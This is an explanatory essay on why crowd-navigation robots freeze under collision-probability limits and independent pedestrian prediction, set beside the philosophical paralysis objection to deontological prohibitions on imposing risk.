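# Robots that freeze in crowds and the problem of moral paralysis under risk

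## Collision limits for robots and moral constraints under risk

Delivery robots sometimes halt in a busy corridor and stay there while people walk past. Robotics engineers call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the usual explanation. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner, the software that chooses its path, rates every way forward as unsafe even though a usable path typically exists. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves.

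Moral philosophers discuss a problem that looks similar. Some moral theories contain prohibitions that no benefit can override. The standard example is the prohibition on killing an innocent person. If such a prohibition also covers acts that only might kill someone, it seems to rule out driving and most other ordinary activities. Philosophers call this the paralysis objection. In both cases, a strict rule about harm is applied where nothing is perfectly safe. How similar the cases are depends on exactly what the robot's rule requires and what the moral rule forbids.

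Robots that halt among pedestrians are easy to find. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week in each of two Seoul districts following commercial delivery robots. The robots often stopped and honked on crowded pavements at lunch hour but ran smoothly at quieter times. People nearly always made way for the robots, which rarely moved aside themselves. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport. One was sweeping by an empty gate when a plane's passengers began to come through. It got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley, in everybody's way, until the cleaning supervisor drove it out by hand.

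We can't tell from these observations what the software was computing, and a halt can be sensible. In one test in *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot*, a person walked slowly ahead of the robot and refused to give way, so the robot stopped and waited. That isn't freezing in Trautman's sense, since there was a real obstruction. But the conditions for freezing are common enough. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the example of a hospital corridor that is almost empty at night and holds up to two people per square metre when the shifts change.

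### The planning loop

A planner repeats a short cycle, typically several times a second. Cameras and laser scanners supply the positions and speeds of nearby people, and the planner predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method assumes that everyone will keep their present speed and direction. Statistical filters add a margin of uncertainty around each predicted position, and neural networks can learn more complicated patterns of movement from recordings of pedestrians. The planner then generates candidate paths and scores them on how likely the robot is to hit someone and how well the path serves the robot's task. The robot drives the first short stretch of the best path, then the planner discards the rest and starts again with new readings.

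*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 works on planning among moving obstacles, and many of the planners it covers follow some version of this cycle. In one version, model predictive control, the planner solves an optimisation problem at every step over a fixed stretch of future time, called the horizon, which moves forward with the robot. Looking ahead lets the robot steer early and gently, but forecasts get less certain the further ahead they reach. Shen and colleagues note that planners that depend on prediction can do worse in dense crowds, where the sensors cover only part of the scene and accurate forecasts are hard to make.

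A robot stays frozen because its planner finds no acceptable candidate path in each planning cycle for as long as the crowd stays thick, not because it made a single decision to stop for good.

### The collision limit

What makes a path acceptable? In many planners it is a rule of this form:

P(collision on the path) ≤ ε

The probability that the robot hits anyone at any point along the path must be no greater than ε (epsilon), a small collision limit that the engineers choose in advance. If ε is 0.01, the planner may accept a path only if its estimated collision risk is one in a hundred or less. This kind of requirement is called a chance constraint. It keeps the probability of a bad event at or below a fixed limit, however much there is to gain by exceeding it.

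de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, write the same condition the other way round. The robot must stay clear of every person, at every moment of the plan, with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Subject to that, the planner picks the path with the lowest value of J, a score that adds up whatever else the engineers care about, such as slow progress or straying from the lane. So the constraint does its work before J has any say. It divides the paths into admissible and inadmissible ones, and J ranks only the admissible.

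Some planners apply the limit to each moment separately rather than to the whole path. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) defines a separate threshold ε<sub>k</sub> for each time step k. Twenty steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk could carry a total risk of between 1 and 20 per cent, depending on how much the dangers at the various steps overlap.

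Sometimes no available path satisfies the collision limit, and engineers then call the problem infeasible. The software needs some fallback for this case, and the obvious one is to brake. Designers commonly treat standing still as the safest thing a robot can do, although somebody can still trip over a stationary robot. De Groot and colleagues warn that a planner that overestimates risk can make its own problem infeasible and leave the robot frozen. Planners that use no probabilities can also freeze a robot. Zhang and colleagues describe geometric methods that search for a speed and direction leading to no collision at all; in a dense crowd there is often none left, and the robot halts.

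The planner can only estimate the P in the formula, the probability that the robot will collide with a particular pedestrian, from its model of how people move. De Groot and colleagues say that when P is estimated this way, their safety guarantee relates to the estimate.

Suppose a man is walking straight towards the robot. A model that predicts he will continue in a straight line might give a 30 per cent chance of collision, while one that predicts he will step aside, as most people do, might give 0.5 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, the robot waits under the first model and drives on under the second, even though the man behaves the same way in both cases. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the model predicts too much sidestepping, the robot will drive into people even though every path it takes satisfies the limit by the model's estimates. Shen and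 colleagues point out that many neural predictors do not give calibrated uncertainties, so events they assign a 10 per cent probability may not happen 10 per cent of the time.

### Constraints and costs

A planner can also handle collisions without any fixed limit, by treating risk as one more cost. It then looks for the path that minimises

J(path) + λ · P(collision on the path)

where λ (lambda) is the price of a collision in the same units as J. Let J be the travel time in seconds and set λ at 1,000. A path with a 2 per cent risk of collision then carries a surcharge of 20 seconds, and the robot will take it in preference to a risk-free path whenever it saves more than that. Under a chance constraint with ε at 1 per cent the same path is inadmissible. It stays inadmissible if it saves an hour, or if the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre.

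A large enough benefit can outweigh any cost, but a constraint is not weighed against benefits at all.

A robot that weighs collision risk against delay can be hard to tell from one with a fixed risk limit just by watching it. If λ is raised to 100,000, the 2 per cent path carries a penalty equivalent to more than half an hour of delay, so the first robot will usually wait for the crowd to thin, as the second would. Zhang and colleagues, whose robot learns from rewards and penalties, observe that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. A halted robot therefore doesn't prove that its software contains a constraint. The designs differ in how they respond to longer delays, because a long enough delay will always get the first robot moving but will never make the second exceed its limit.

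Engineers also combine constraints with costs. Shen and colleagues describe a planner by Chen and colleagues that strictly constrains risk in the immediate future and counts risk further ahead as a cost. This makes some sense because forecasts quickly become less reliable. A collision predicted for half a second from now deserves more trust than one predicted for five seconds from now.

### Deontology and the drive to the shop

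Moral philosophy has its own version of this difference. Consequentialists hold that the right choice is the one that brings about the best state of affairs, so they weigh every harm against the benefits. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the disagreement with a surgeon who could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing one healthy patient for his organs. If the act has no other important consequences, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. A deontologist says the surgeon must not, even to save five lives.

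An absolute constraint is a moral prohibition that no amount of good can outweigh. It is structured much like the planner's rule. The surgeon must first rule out the killing, and may only then ask which of the remaining options does the most good.

Many deontologists do not treat moral constraints as absolute. Rawling's *Deontology* describes some who defend prohibitions that hold only up to a threshold. This threshold concerns how much good is at stake, unlike the collision limit ε, which is a probability. Even Robert Nozick, famous for his strict view of rights, allowed that infringing them might be permissible to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", as Smith notes in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*.

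The surgeon knows that the healthy patient will die, but most everyday choices carry only a chance of harm. Nearly every moral theory agrees that someone driving to the shop for milk may not run over a pedestrian to get there sooner. But even a driver who keeps to the speed limit and pays attention exposes each person along the road to a small chance of injury, because brakes fail and children run out between parked cars. Exposing another person to a chance of harm is called risk imposition, and a driver who hurts nobody has still imposed risks on everyone the car passed.

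Smith uses an example to explain why we might worry about a harm that never happened. Someone spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in it, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the man never learns of it. He has suffered no injury or fright, yet hardly anyone would call the act permissible, and Smith thinks it violates the man's rights. A morality that prohibited only actually causing harm would not prohibit this act. That is a reason to extend the prohibition to putting people at risk, but the extended prohibition would also cover the driver with the milk.

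A consequentialist can weigh the value of the driver's trip against the tiny expected harm, and the trip's value is usually greater. Someone who holds an absolute constraint against killing cannot weigh them this way if the constraint also covers risks. By itself, the instruction "do not kill the innocent" does not specify an ε, the probability of death above which an act is forbidden.

Some deontologists would avoid the problem by appealing to a traditional view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the absolute prohibition applies only to what a person intends, either as an end or as a means. On this view, good enough consequences may justify merely risking a death. The driver going to buy milk intends nobody's death, so the prohibition does not apply to the trip. The planner cannot avoid the problem this way, because a chance constraint depends only on probability,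 not intention. If the frozen robot resembles a follower of deontological rules, those rules must cover risks as well as intended harms.

### What the comparison has to settle

A chance constraint is laxer than an absolute ban on risk because it tolerates any risk up to ε, but it forbids anything above ε just as absolutely. Robust optimisation is stricter, since it requires the plan to avoid collision under every movement that people could possibly make. De Groot and colleagues set it aside because the full set of possible movements is often unavailable or makes the plans too conservative. Robots can therefore freeze even when their planners' designers have already accepted some risk.

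A frozen robot may be a practical example of the paralysis that, according to the paralysis objection, moral rules would cause. One reason to think so is that the robot's rule itself seems to be at fault, since it ignores everything the robot could gain by moving and, in a crowd, permits it only to stand still. The main reason for doubt is a 2010 explanation that attributes freezing to planners that predict each pedestrian separately. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, still attributes freezing to much the same problem, the planner's failure to model how people make room. If that is right, the robot halts because it misjudges the risk. The paralysis objection does not depend on such a mistake, because the driver on the way to the shop may have estimated the very small but real danger to pedestrians exactly.

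## The objection that a ban on risk forbids almost every act

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be for one person to impose it on another without violating that person's rights. He was defending natural rights, which people are supposed to have whatever the law says. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, reports that Nozick called the problems of risk "serious" for theories of natural rights and found it "difficult to see" a solution.

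Other philosophers were more pessimistic. The Risk Thesis, as McCarthy calls it, holds that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He credits Judith Jarvis Thomson with a series of arguments against it. Dennis McKerlie argued in 1986 that no adequate theory of rights could explain which risks people may impose. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) recounts how philosophers then extended the argument from rights to deontology in general. Shelly Kagan, for instance, argued that a deontologist must count all risks as wrongful, none, or only those above some arbitrary level, and he found no version satisfactory.

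Written out in steps, the paralysis objection runs as follows:

1. An act that infringes someone's rights is wrong, however much good it does.
2. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm.
3. Almost every act exposes somebody to some risk of harm.
4. So almost every act is wrong.

Nobody who presents this argument believes its conclusion. They use it to show that step 1 or step 2 is false, because step 3 is hard to deny. Smith gives the example of a man making toast. The toaster could start a fire that kills his neighbour, though the odds are something like one in billions. The argument also works without mentioning rights, if an absolute constraint against killing forbids any risk of killing.

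Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have a separate paralysis argument based on the distant effects of our acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also treats this difficulty separately from constraints under risk.

### The skier and the avalanche

A driver can at least plead that he doesn't intend to hit anyone. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a case where that plea is no use. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody can tell whether he means to kill the ten or simply hasn't noticed them. (This is Michael Smith; the toaster and revolver examples come from Martin Smith.)

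If the skier means to kill, he is an attacker, and a constraint against killing innocent people doesn't protect him. If he hasn't noticed anyone, he is innocent, and an absolute constraint forbids shooting him even though ten others will die. In either case, whoever shoots him does so on purpose and is uncertain only about whether the skier is innocent.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) uses this kind of uncertainty against the doctrine of double effect, the view that absolute prohibitions cover only intended harm. A defender of the doctrine might say that the shooter intends to kill this skier but doesn't intend to kill *an innocent person*, since he would have shot a murderer just as readily. Huemer applies the same excuse to a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot could say that he didn't need the inhabitants to be innocent,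 since bombing a city full of soldiers would have served his plan equally well.

Supporters of the doctrine can't accept that excuse, because this bombing is their standard example of a forbidden act. So they have to condemn intentionally harming people when there is good reason to believe those people are innocent. They then need to explain how probable the victim's innocence must be, which raises the problem of risk again.

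Huemer notes that many absolutists would reject the premise of the skier case because they think it permissible to kill someone who unintentionally threatens other people's lives. He therefore works mainly with criminal trials. Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person, and few people would dispute this rule. However, courts can never be completely certain that a defendant is guilty.

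### Any probability, certainty or a threshold

Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that a defendant is innocent. Huemer sees three rules that an absolutist could adopt.

Under *zero risk tolerance*, the prohibition applies whenever p is above zero. If a man is on trial for several murders and the evidence leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is innocent, the judge must let him go, even if he will almost certainly kill again. Evidence never brings p down to zero, so the judge must release every other defendant too. Some prohibitions, such as Kant's absolute ban on breaking promises, would have even worse results. Anything a person does might break a promise that he made long ago and has forgotten, so zero risk tolerance would make every act wrong, including staying in bed. A ban on killing is a little less severe, because someone who stays in bed endangers fewer people than someone who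 drives.

Under *maximal risk tolerance*, the prohibition applies only when p equals 1. Suppose a defendant is 99.99% likely to be innocent, and a mob will burn down half the city unless the court hangs somebody. Because p is just below 1, the judge may hang him if the benefit is large enough. A ban on killing wouldn't apply to Russian roulette with five bullets in six chambers either. The prohibition is still nominally absolute, but almost nothing in real life is certain enough to trigger it.

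The *threshold view* sets a risk level t between 0 and 1. The prohibition is absolute above t, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk below t. If t is 1 per cent, the judge may convict the probable murderer but may not hang the probable innocent, as most people would expect of a court.

The threshold view comes close to a planner's rule, with t in place of the collision limit ε. But a moral risk below t still has to be worth taking, whereas a planner may treat two paths as equally safe if both satisfy the limit. The threshold view also has a problem when risks accumulate. Smith and Jackson add a second skier, which makes each shot permissible alone but not both together. Some defenders reply that each skier's rights must be considered separately.

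Huemer would give up absolute prohibitions. If the certainty of punishing an innocent person counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of doing so counts with weight p × W, so a 1 per cent chance has a hundredth of the weight. This weighting has the same form as the penalty term λ · P(collision) in a robot's planner. It removes the paralysis, but it allows a large enough benefit to outweigh even a certain injustice. Huemer thinks W can be so large that only extreme circumstances would justify such an injustice, and he doubts that there is evidence for anything stricter.

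### Safety first, whatever the cost

An absolutist who dislikes that outcome can rank moral aims instead of setting a probability threshold. A higher aim has lexical priority over a lower one if the lower aim matters only when options do equally well on the higher one. Lee-Stronach illustrates this with an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. Passengers would enjoy the faster ride, but more pedestrians might die. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death.

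Critics often represent her belief by giving a death an infinite negative value. They then apply expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results and recommends the option with the highest total. But any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity:

0.5 × (−∞) = −∞  and  0.000000001 × (−∞) = −∞

Some pedestrians might die under the present speed limit too, so both options get the same score. The official may then choose either, even if one is much more dangerous. Lee-Stronach calls this the Permissiveness Problem. Earlier writers had said that lexical priority would likely lead to paralysis, with every option wrong because every option is risky. But if the rule is to choose the highest-scoring option, every option is permitted when all the scores are equal.

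Lee-Stronach blames the infinities. The official only needs to hold that safety comes first, and she can hold that without saying that it matters infinitely more. He gives each option two ordinary scores, one for safety and one for passenger satisfaction, and compares the expected safety scores first. In his example, pedestrians have a 5 per cent chance of being careless:

| Option | Safety if pedestrians are careless | Safety if they are careful | Expected safety | Passenger satisfaction |
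|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raise the limit | −1,000 | 0 | −50 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | −2 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |

Keeping the limit is safer, so the official never considers the last column. Both options carry some risk of a death, but the rule can still rank them.

That repair leaves what Lee-Stronach calls the Low Risk Problem, in which arbitrarily small probabilities make an act impermissible. Suppose the safety scores were −0.1000001 for raising the limit and −0.1 for keeping it, and that the higher limit would save a million people half an hour every day. The official would still have to keep the lower limit. The passengers' time would matter only if the safety scores tied exactly, which hardly ever happens. Likewise, a driver who ranked pedestrians' safety this way would rarely go out for milk, because staying at home is nearly always slightly safer for them. Unlike someone who follows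 zero risk tolerance in Kant's promising case, she would have a permissible option, but it would nearly always be to stay at home.

One remedy is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this discounting and lists Kagan and Lee-Stronach among the philosophers who use the idea in work on absolutism and risk. Discounting raises Nozick's question again in another form, because somebody has to decide how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. Lee-Stronach calls a third difficulty for lexical priorities the Agglomeration Problem.

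Lee-Stronach also questions whether absolutists ever had to accept that every available act can be wrong. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, he separates two kinds of absolutism. Under option absolutism, an act is wrong because of its own features, whatever else the person could have done. Relational absolutism compares the act with the alternatives, so an act might be wrong because a less wrongful one was available. If all of a person's options are dangerous and an option absolutist rule bans them all, she has no permissible choice, but under relational absolutism she can take the least dangerous one. In his thesis, he argues that few existing moral theories, if any, are option absolutist.

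A planner with a chance constraint follows an option absolutist rule. A path whose risk exceeds the limit fails even if every other path is worse, so when no path passes, the constraint gives the planner no way to choose among them. A relational rule would always give the planner an answer, but that answer could well be to stand still, for the same reason that the cautious driver stays at home.

### A right against high risks only

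People who think in terms of rights can apply the threshold view by revising step 2 to say that everyone has a right against high risks of harm but not against low ones. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person then violates a right, but making toast does not.

Smith describes a version of Russian roulette whose risk falls below the threshold. Suppose the right covers only risks above one in 500,000. A man has 100,000 revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at a sleeping neighbour. With six chambers to each revolver, the risk of death is one in 600,000, so the neighbour has no right against it. Yet hardly anyone would say the man may do this for fun, and Smith thinks a bystander could use force to stop him. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because adding more unloaded revolvers would bring the risk below the new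 threshold too.

Nozick suggested that Russian roulette differs from ordinary risky activities because it has no value for society and isn't a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith is unconvinced, because if very few people owned toasters, making toast would be unusual, but it still wouldn't be like firing a revolver at someone's head.

The threshold also gives odd results when a small risk falls on many people. In an example that McCarthy adapted from McKerlie, a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river with a million people downstream. Smith supposes that dumping in the pond would expose the neighbour to a one in a thousand risk of harm, while dumping in the river would expose each person downstream to a one in a million risk. If those million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is almost two in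 three. Yet a threshold between the two individual risks protects only the neighbour, so as far as rights are concerned, the man should use the river.

A threshold is also hard to apply. A right is supposed to settle what people may do to one another, but if the line is set at a risk of one in 500,000, a driver cannot find out whether today's trip exposes a particular pedestrian to a risk of one in 400,000 or one in 600,000. Even with perfect measurements, the driver would need some reason to put the line there rather than ten times higher or lower. Until supporters of a threshold can give that reason, they have not said which risks violate rights.

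### Paying for the risk

McCarthy keeps the right against every risk, however small, and gives up step 1. He imagines needing a small amount of a drug to save his life when the only person who has any is away on holiday. He may take it, but he then owes the owner compensation. He would owe nothing if the other person had no property right in the drug. Following Thomson, McCarthy concludes that he owes compensation because he infringed a right. Since he was permitted to take the drug, it must sometimes be permissible to infringe rights.

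On his account, an infringement is permissible, roughly, if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right is infringed. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. Everyday risks are tiny burdens, and modest benefits can justify them. Speeding usually needs a stronger justification, such as getting a badly injured passenger to hospital. Exposing somebody to high levels of radiation would be so great a burden that normally nothing could justify it.

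This handles the river case well, since dumping the chemical there would infringe a million people's rights. It has more difficulty distinguishing between two acts that carry equal risks. McCarthy compares taking a Sunday drive that imposes a one in a million risk of death on a man called Jones with playing Russian roulette on him using a million-chamber revolver. If the driver and the gunman get the same pleasure, the good and the burden are equal in both cases, but most people would allow only the drive.

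McCarthy suggests that the gunman's intention makes the difference, because imposing the risk is part of the gunman's reason for acting. Smith offers a strong counterexample in which a man whose toaster has broken agrees to play low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour in exchange for a slice of toast. The man wants only the toast and would gladly get it without endangering anybody, but his act is still hardly better than playing for the thrill of it.

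A related complaint is that this account makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, a person's right can weigh less than somebody else's wish for toast instead of bread. Smith points out that someone who rejects absolute rights, and would allow the theft of the drug to save a life, could still insist that nobody may infringe a right merely for pleasure. That principle is much weaker than absolutism, but combined with the Risk Thesis it forbids making toast and many other small pleasures, so denying that rights are absolute is not enough to escape the paralysis objection.

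The debt in the drug example raises the question of whether a driver who infringes the rights of everyone along the road owes them all compensation.

Suppose that a trip for milk exposes 500 people to a one in a billion risk of death each, and that we put the loss of a life at £2 million. Compensation for the risk would then be a fifth of a penny per person, or £1 in total. The driver could easily afford that, but it would be impractical to find 500 strangers, work out how close each of them was to the car and pay them. If the trip is permissible only on condition that the driver pays, the driver has to stay at home, and the paralysis returns. If the trip is permissible anyway, the driver incurs 500 debts that will never be paid, and so does everyone else who goes out that day. A duty that everybody constantly breaches gives little guidance about which risks to take.

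The obvious alternative is to pay only when somebody gets hurt, much as drivers and their insurers do now. Legal practice offers some support for a link between risk and liability. McCarthy suggests that existing practices of compensation reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risks. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend this theory against objections that it conflicts with central features of negligence law. But even if the theory fits the law, it may not explain what a driver owes to people he put at risk but did not harm.

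The answer depends partly on whether being at risk is itself a kind of harm. If it is, all 500 people along the road have been harmed, and the ordinary case for compensation applies to every trip. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) observes that if risk is not a harm, those who still want compensation for it may have to give up the idea that compensation requires loss or harm.

Paying only after an accident avoids the 500 tiny debts and would let ordinary life go on. But if two drivers take identical risks, one may owe a fortune and the other nothing. That is tolerable as a way of sharing the costs of accidents, but it undermines the argument from the drug, which took the debt as evidence that someone had infringed a right. The lucky driver owes nothing, and neither does the man who fired an empty chamber at a sleeper, although his case first made a right against risk look necessary.

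## A planner that predicts each pedestrian separately

Unlike the paralysis objection, the standard explanation of frozen robots starts with a planner that misjudges the risks. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) blamed independent prediction, which means forecasting each person's path as if the robot's own movement did not affect it. Almost everyone building robots for crowded places did this at the time.

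### Predict first, plan second

In the late 1990s a robot called RHINO guided visitors round the Deutsches Museum in Bonn, and MINERVA soon followed at the Smithsonian in Washington. Trautman credits the two projects with inspiring a wide range of later work, including robots for nursing homes and household chores. Nearly every study before 2010 used the same design, known as predict-then-act, according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017).

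The software fixes its forecasts before it searches for a path, so the forecast for a person stays the same even if a candidate path takes the robot straight towards them. Trautman calls the name "predict-then-act" a misnomer because the robot's actions influence how people respond.

Engineers kept the two stages apart to limit computation. Predicting five people separately takes five forecasts. But Trautman estimates that a planner that samples the joint movements of n people and a robot over T time steps needs on the order of 2<sup>2nT</sup> samples to cover the possibilities. For five people and ten steps, that is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

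### How a forecast fills a corridor

Many planners of this kind track people with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter estimates each person's position and how uncertain that estimate is, which engineers draw as an ellipse around the position. Each new measurement shrinks the ellipse. Future positions can't be measured yet, so the ellipse grows the further ahead the filter predicts.

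For someone who is expected to keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, the variance of the predicted position (the square of its standard deviation σ) after t seconds has three parts:

σ²(t) = σ₀² + σᵥ²t² + N(t)

Here σ₀ is the uncertainty about where the person is now, σᵥ is the uncertainty about their velocity, and N(t) covers the changes of pace and direction they may make on the way. Du Toit and Burdick (2010), in *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments*, ran simulations in which σ₀ was 0.1 metres and σᵥ was 0.1 metres per second. With their settings, the three parts of the variance after five seconds are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.71 square metres, so σ is about a metre. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from N(t), so measuring the person's present position and velocity more precisely would not help much.

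In a hypothetical example, a person walks down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide towards a robot. Each is half a metre wide, and uncertainty about the person's position grows at this rate. The planner keeps the robot clear of everywhere the person might be within two standard deviations to either side, which amounts to limiting the probability of a collision to a little over 2 per cent.

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation (m) | Width the person might occupy (m) | Clear width on each side (m) |
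|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 3.38 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 4.44 | none |

If the robot and the person would meet in four seconds, the planner calculates only 0.31 metres of free space on either side, too little for the robot to pass. There are actually 1.75 metres of free floor on each side of the person, who may never leave the middle of the corridor.

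A single pedestrian blocks the robot only briefly. Once they are three seconds from meeting, the clear width is 0.78 metres and the robot can pass. But in a busy corridor, somebody else is always about four seconds away, so the planner may never find a path that clears everyone within its horizon. Trautman illustrates this with a robot facing a mass of overlapping ellipses, with question marks where a path should be.

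Newer predictors also become less certain as they look further ahead. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) describes a test in which a person walked in circles around a small wheeled robot. The prediction model did not fully capture the circling, and the area of uncertainty was much larger for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones. Once the person stood still, the area shrank to almost nothing over about three seconds.

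Planning without any forecast is worse. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) compares a planner that uses predicted movements with a baseline that checks only where people are now. The baseline succeeded in 78 per cent of trials in sparse crowds and 18 per cent in dense ones. Most of its failures there were collisions, because pedestrians moved into its path. The predictive planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but in dense crowds its forecasts covered so much of the floor that the robot often waited for people to move away.

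The researchers distinguish this waiting from classical freezing, which they attribute to having no collision-free path at the current moment. In Trautman's broader account, the robot also halts because of where people might be a few seconds later, so much of this waiting would probably count as freezing.

### Counting on later measurements

To keep the ellipses from growing, some engineers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Knowing where a person is going also helps, and Trautman notes that it narrows the forecast along the whole route, not only near the destination.

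Du Toit and Burdick improved on earlier planners by accounting for the new measurements a robot will take as it moves. Similarly, a driver following a lorry can't tell exactly where it will be in ten seconds, but she knows that she will be able to see it then. Earlier planners planned as if the robot would drive the whole route on the readings it already had.

But nobody knows in advance what the new measurements will be. Du Toit and Burdick separate two effects of a measurement on a forecast. It moves the centre of the ellipse by an amount that depends on the reading. It also shrinks the ellipse, and in the simple mathematical models they use, the amount of shrinkage does not depend on the reading, so their planner can calculate it beforehand. For the centre, the planner assumes the most probable reading, which leaves the centre where the forecast had put it.

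Trautman and Krause later described this assumption as "effectively hallucinating" measurements. That is a little harsh, because the robot will be better informed when it gets there, and Du Toit and Burdick report a proof that the assumption adds no artificial information, at least in those simple models.

The method was tested in simulation with a limit of 1 per cent on the chance of collision with each person at each time step. In one test, two simulated people came towards the robot side by side. The robot and both people were discs a metre across, and the people's centres were 4 metres apart, leaving 3 metres of clear floor between them. A planner that ignored future measurements could not find a way between the two growing ellipses and sent the robot round both people, while the new planner sent it between them.

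Du Toit and Burdick then ran 200 simulations in which two people crossed the robot's path from random starting points. Their method gave a shorter route than the older one in 72 per cent of cases. The route was at least 10 per cent shorter in 37.5 per cent of cases and at least 20 per cent shorter in 17.5 per cent.

The method needs more care when a person might be heading for either of two places. In a simulation in *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, and Uncertain Environments* (Du Toit, 2010), the planner assumed the most probable sensor reading overall, so it predicted that the less likely destination would be ruled out, even though the person was going there. Du Toit corrected this by assuming a separate most likely reading for each destination. The robot could then pass between two people whose destinations were uncertain, which the older planner was practically unable to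 do.

In all these tests there was already enough room for the robot, and the planner only had to keep its uncertainty small enough to find it. In the side-by-side test, the robot needed a gap of 1 metre and had one of 3 metres. If the two people had walked with their centres 1.5 metres apart, the gap would have been half a metre wide, too narrow for the robot however small the ellipses were.

### Freezing with perfect prediction

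Trautman and Krause make the stronger claim that a robot can freeze even if its planner knows exactly where everybody will walk. Trautman's thesis gives the argument using a cost J, which here is the path length plus a penalty for each collision.

Suppose the planner has the exact future path of every person in a room. Each prediction is then a line instead of an ellipse, and the planner has to find a route between people as they move. Adding another person can never reduce the lowest possible J. If the room stays the same size while the number of people grows, their paths eventually fill the floor, and the lowest possible J rises without limit. Replacing the lines with ellipses makes the problem worse, because each person might then be in more places.

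Even standing still does not keep J low. The planner predicts that each person will walk along a fixed line, so it counts a collision for everyone whose line crosses the robot's position, although a real crowd would walk round it.

Trautman and Krause express the point as a lower bound, which Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, reproduce in a later presentation. In words and symbols, it is:

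E[min J(path | all future positions)] ≤ expected cost of the best possible planner

On the left, the planner learns the whole future before choosing, so it can pick the lowest-cost path for each possible future. E is the average of those lowest costs, weighted by how likely each future is. The right side is the lowest average cost any planner could achieve while learning about people's movements only as they happen. Such a planner can't do better on average than one that has all the information from the start.

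A made-up example shows what the bound rules out. A row of people is approaching with one gap in it, which is equally likely to end up on the left or the right. The robot takes 20 seconds to get through the gap, or 40 if it heads for the wrong side first, so choosing a side at once takes 30 seconds on average. Waiting to see where the gap appears takes 25 seconds. A perfect forecast would reduce the time to 20 seconds, and no forecast could reduce it further.

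Now suppose the row has no gap and going round it takes 60 seconds in every possible future. The left-hand side of the inequality is then also 60. Better forecasts can't save the robot any time, because it would have to go round the row even if it knew exactly where everyone would be.

The same is true of a planner with a collision limit. If everyone's future path is certain, the probability of collision on any path the robot takes is either 0 or 1. Every path through the closed row has a collision probability of 1, so raising the limit ε from 1 per cent to 50 per cent would not make any of them acceptable.

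People often walk shoulder to shoulder, and Trautman's thesis illustrates a few pedestrians doing so in an otherwise sparse crowd. Although the predictions have hardly any uncertainty, the planner takes the robot around the whole group, even if the people would let it through.

In another example, from a run in a university cafeteria, the planner's predictions did not include anyone making room, so the planner chose a wide detour and the robot hit the wall while moving out of people's way. Recorded tracks show the diners passing between one another. Trautman asks readers to imagine a room full of people who all planned as the robot did, each trying to walk along the wall.

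The thesis also includes tracks of a group of pedestrians who meet someone walking the other way. Before they notice the person, their projected paths run side by side with no gap between them. A moment later, they spread out and make an opening. A planner that predicted each pedestrian separately would have found no way through. Its forecast would have been right if nobody had approached.

The "perfect" prediction in this argument is limited because it gives the planner one fixed future for each person, whatever the robot does. A forecast of how each person would respond to each possible robot path would have included the opening. Trautman concludes that the planning problem itself is badly posed, because the model of how people move leaves out the robot.

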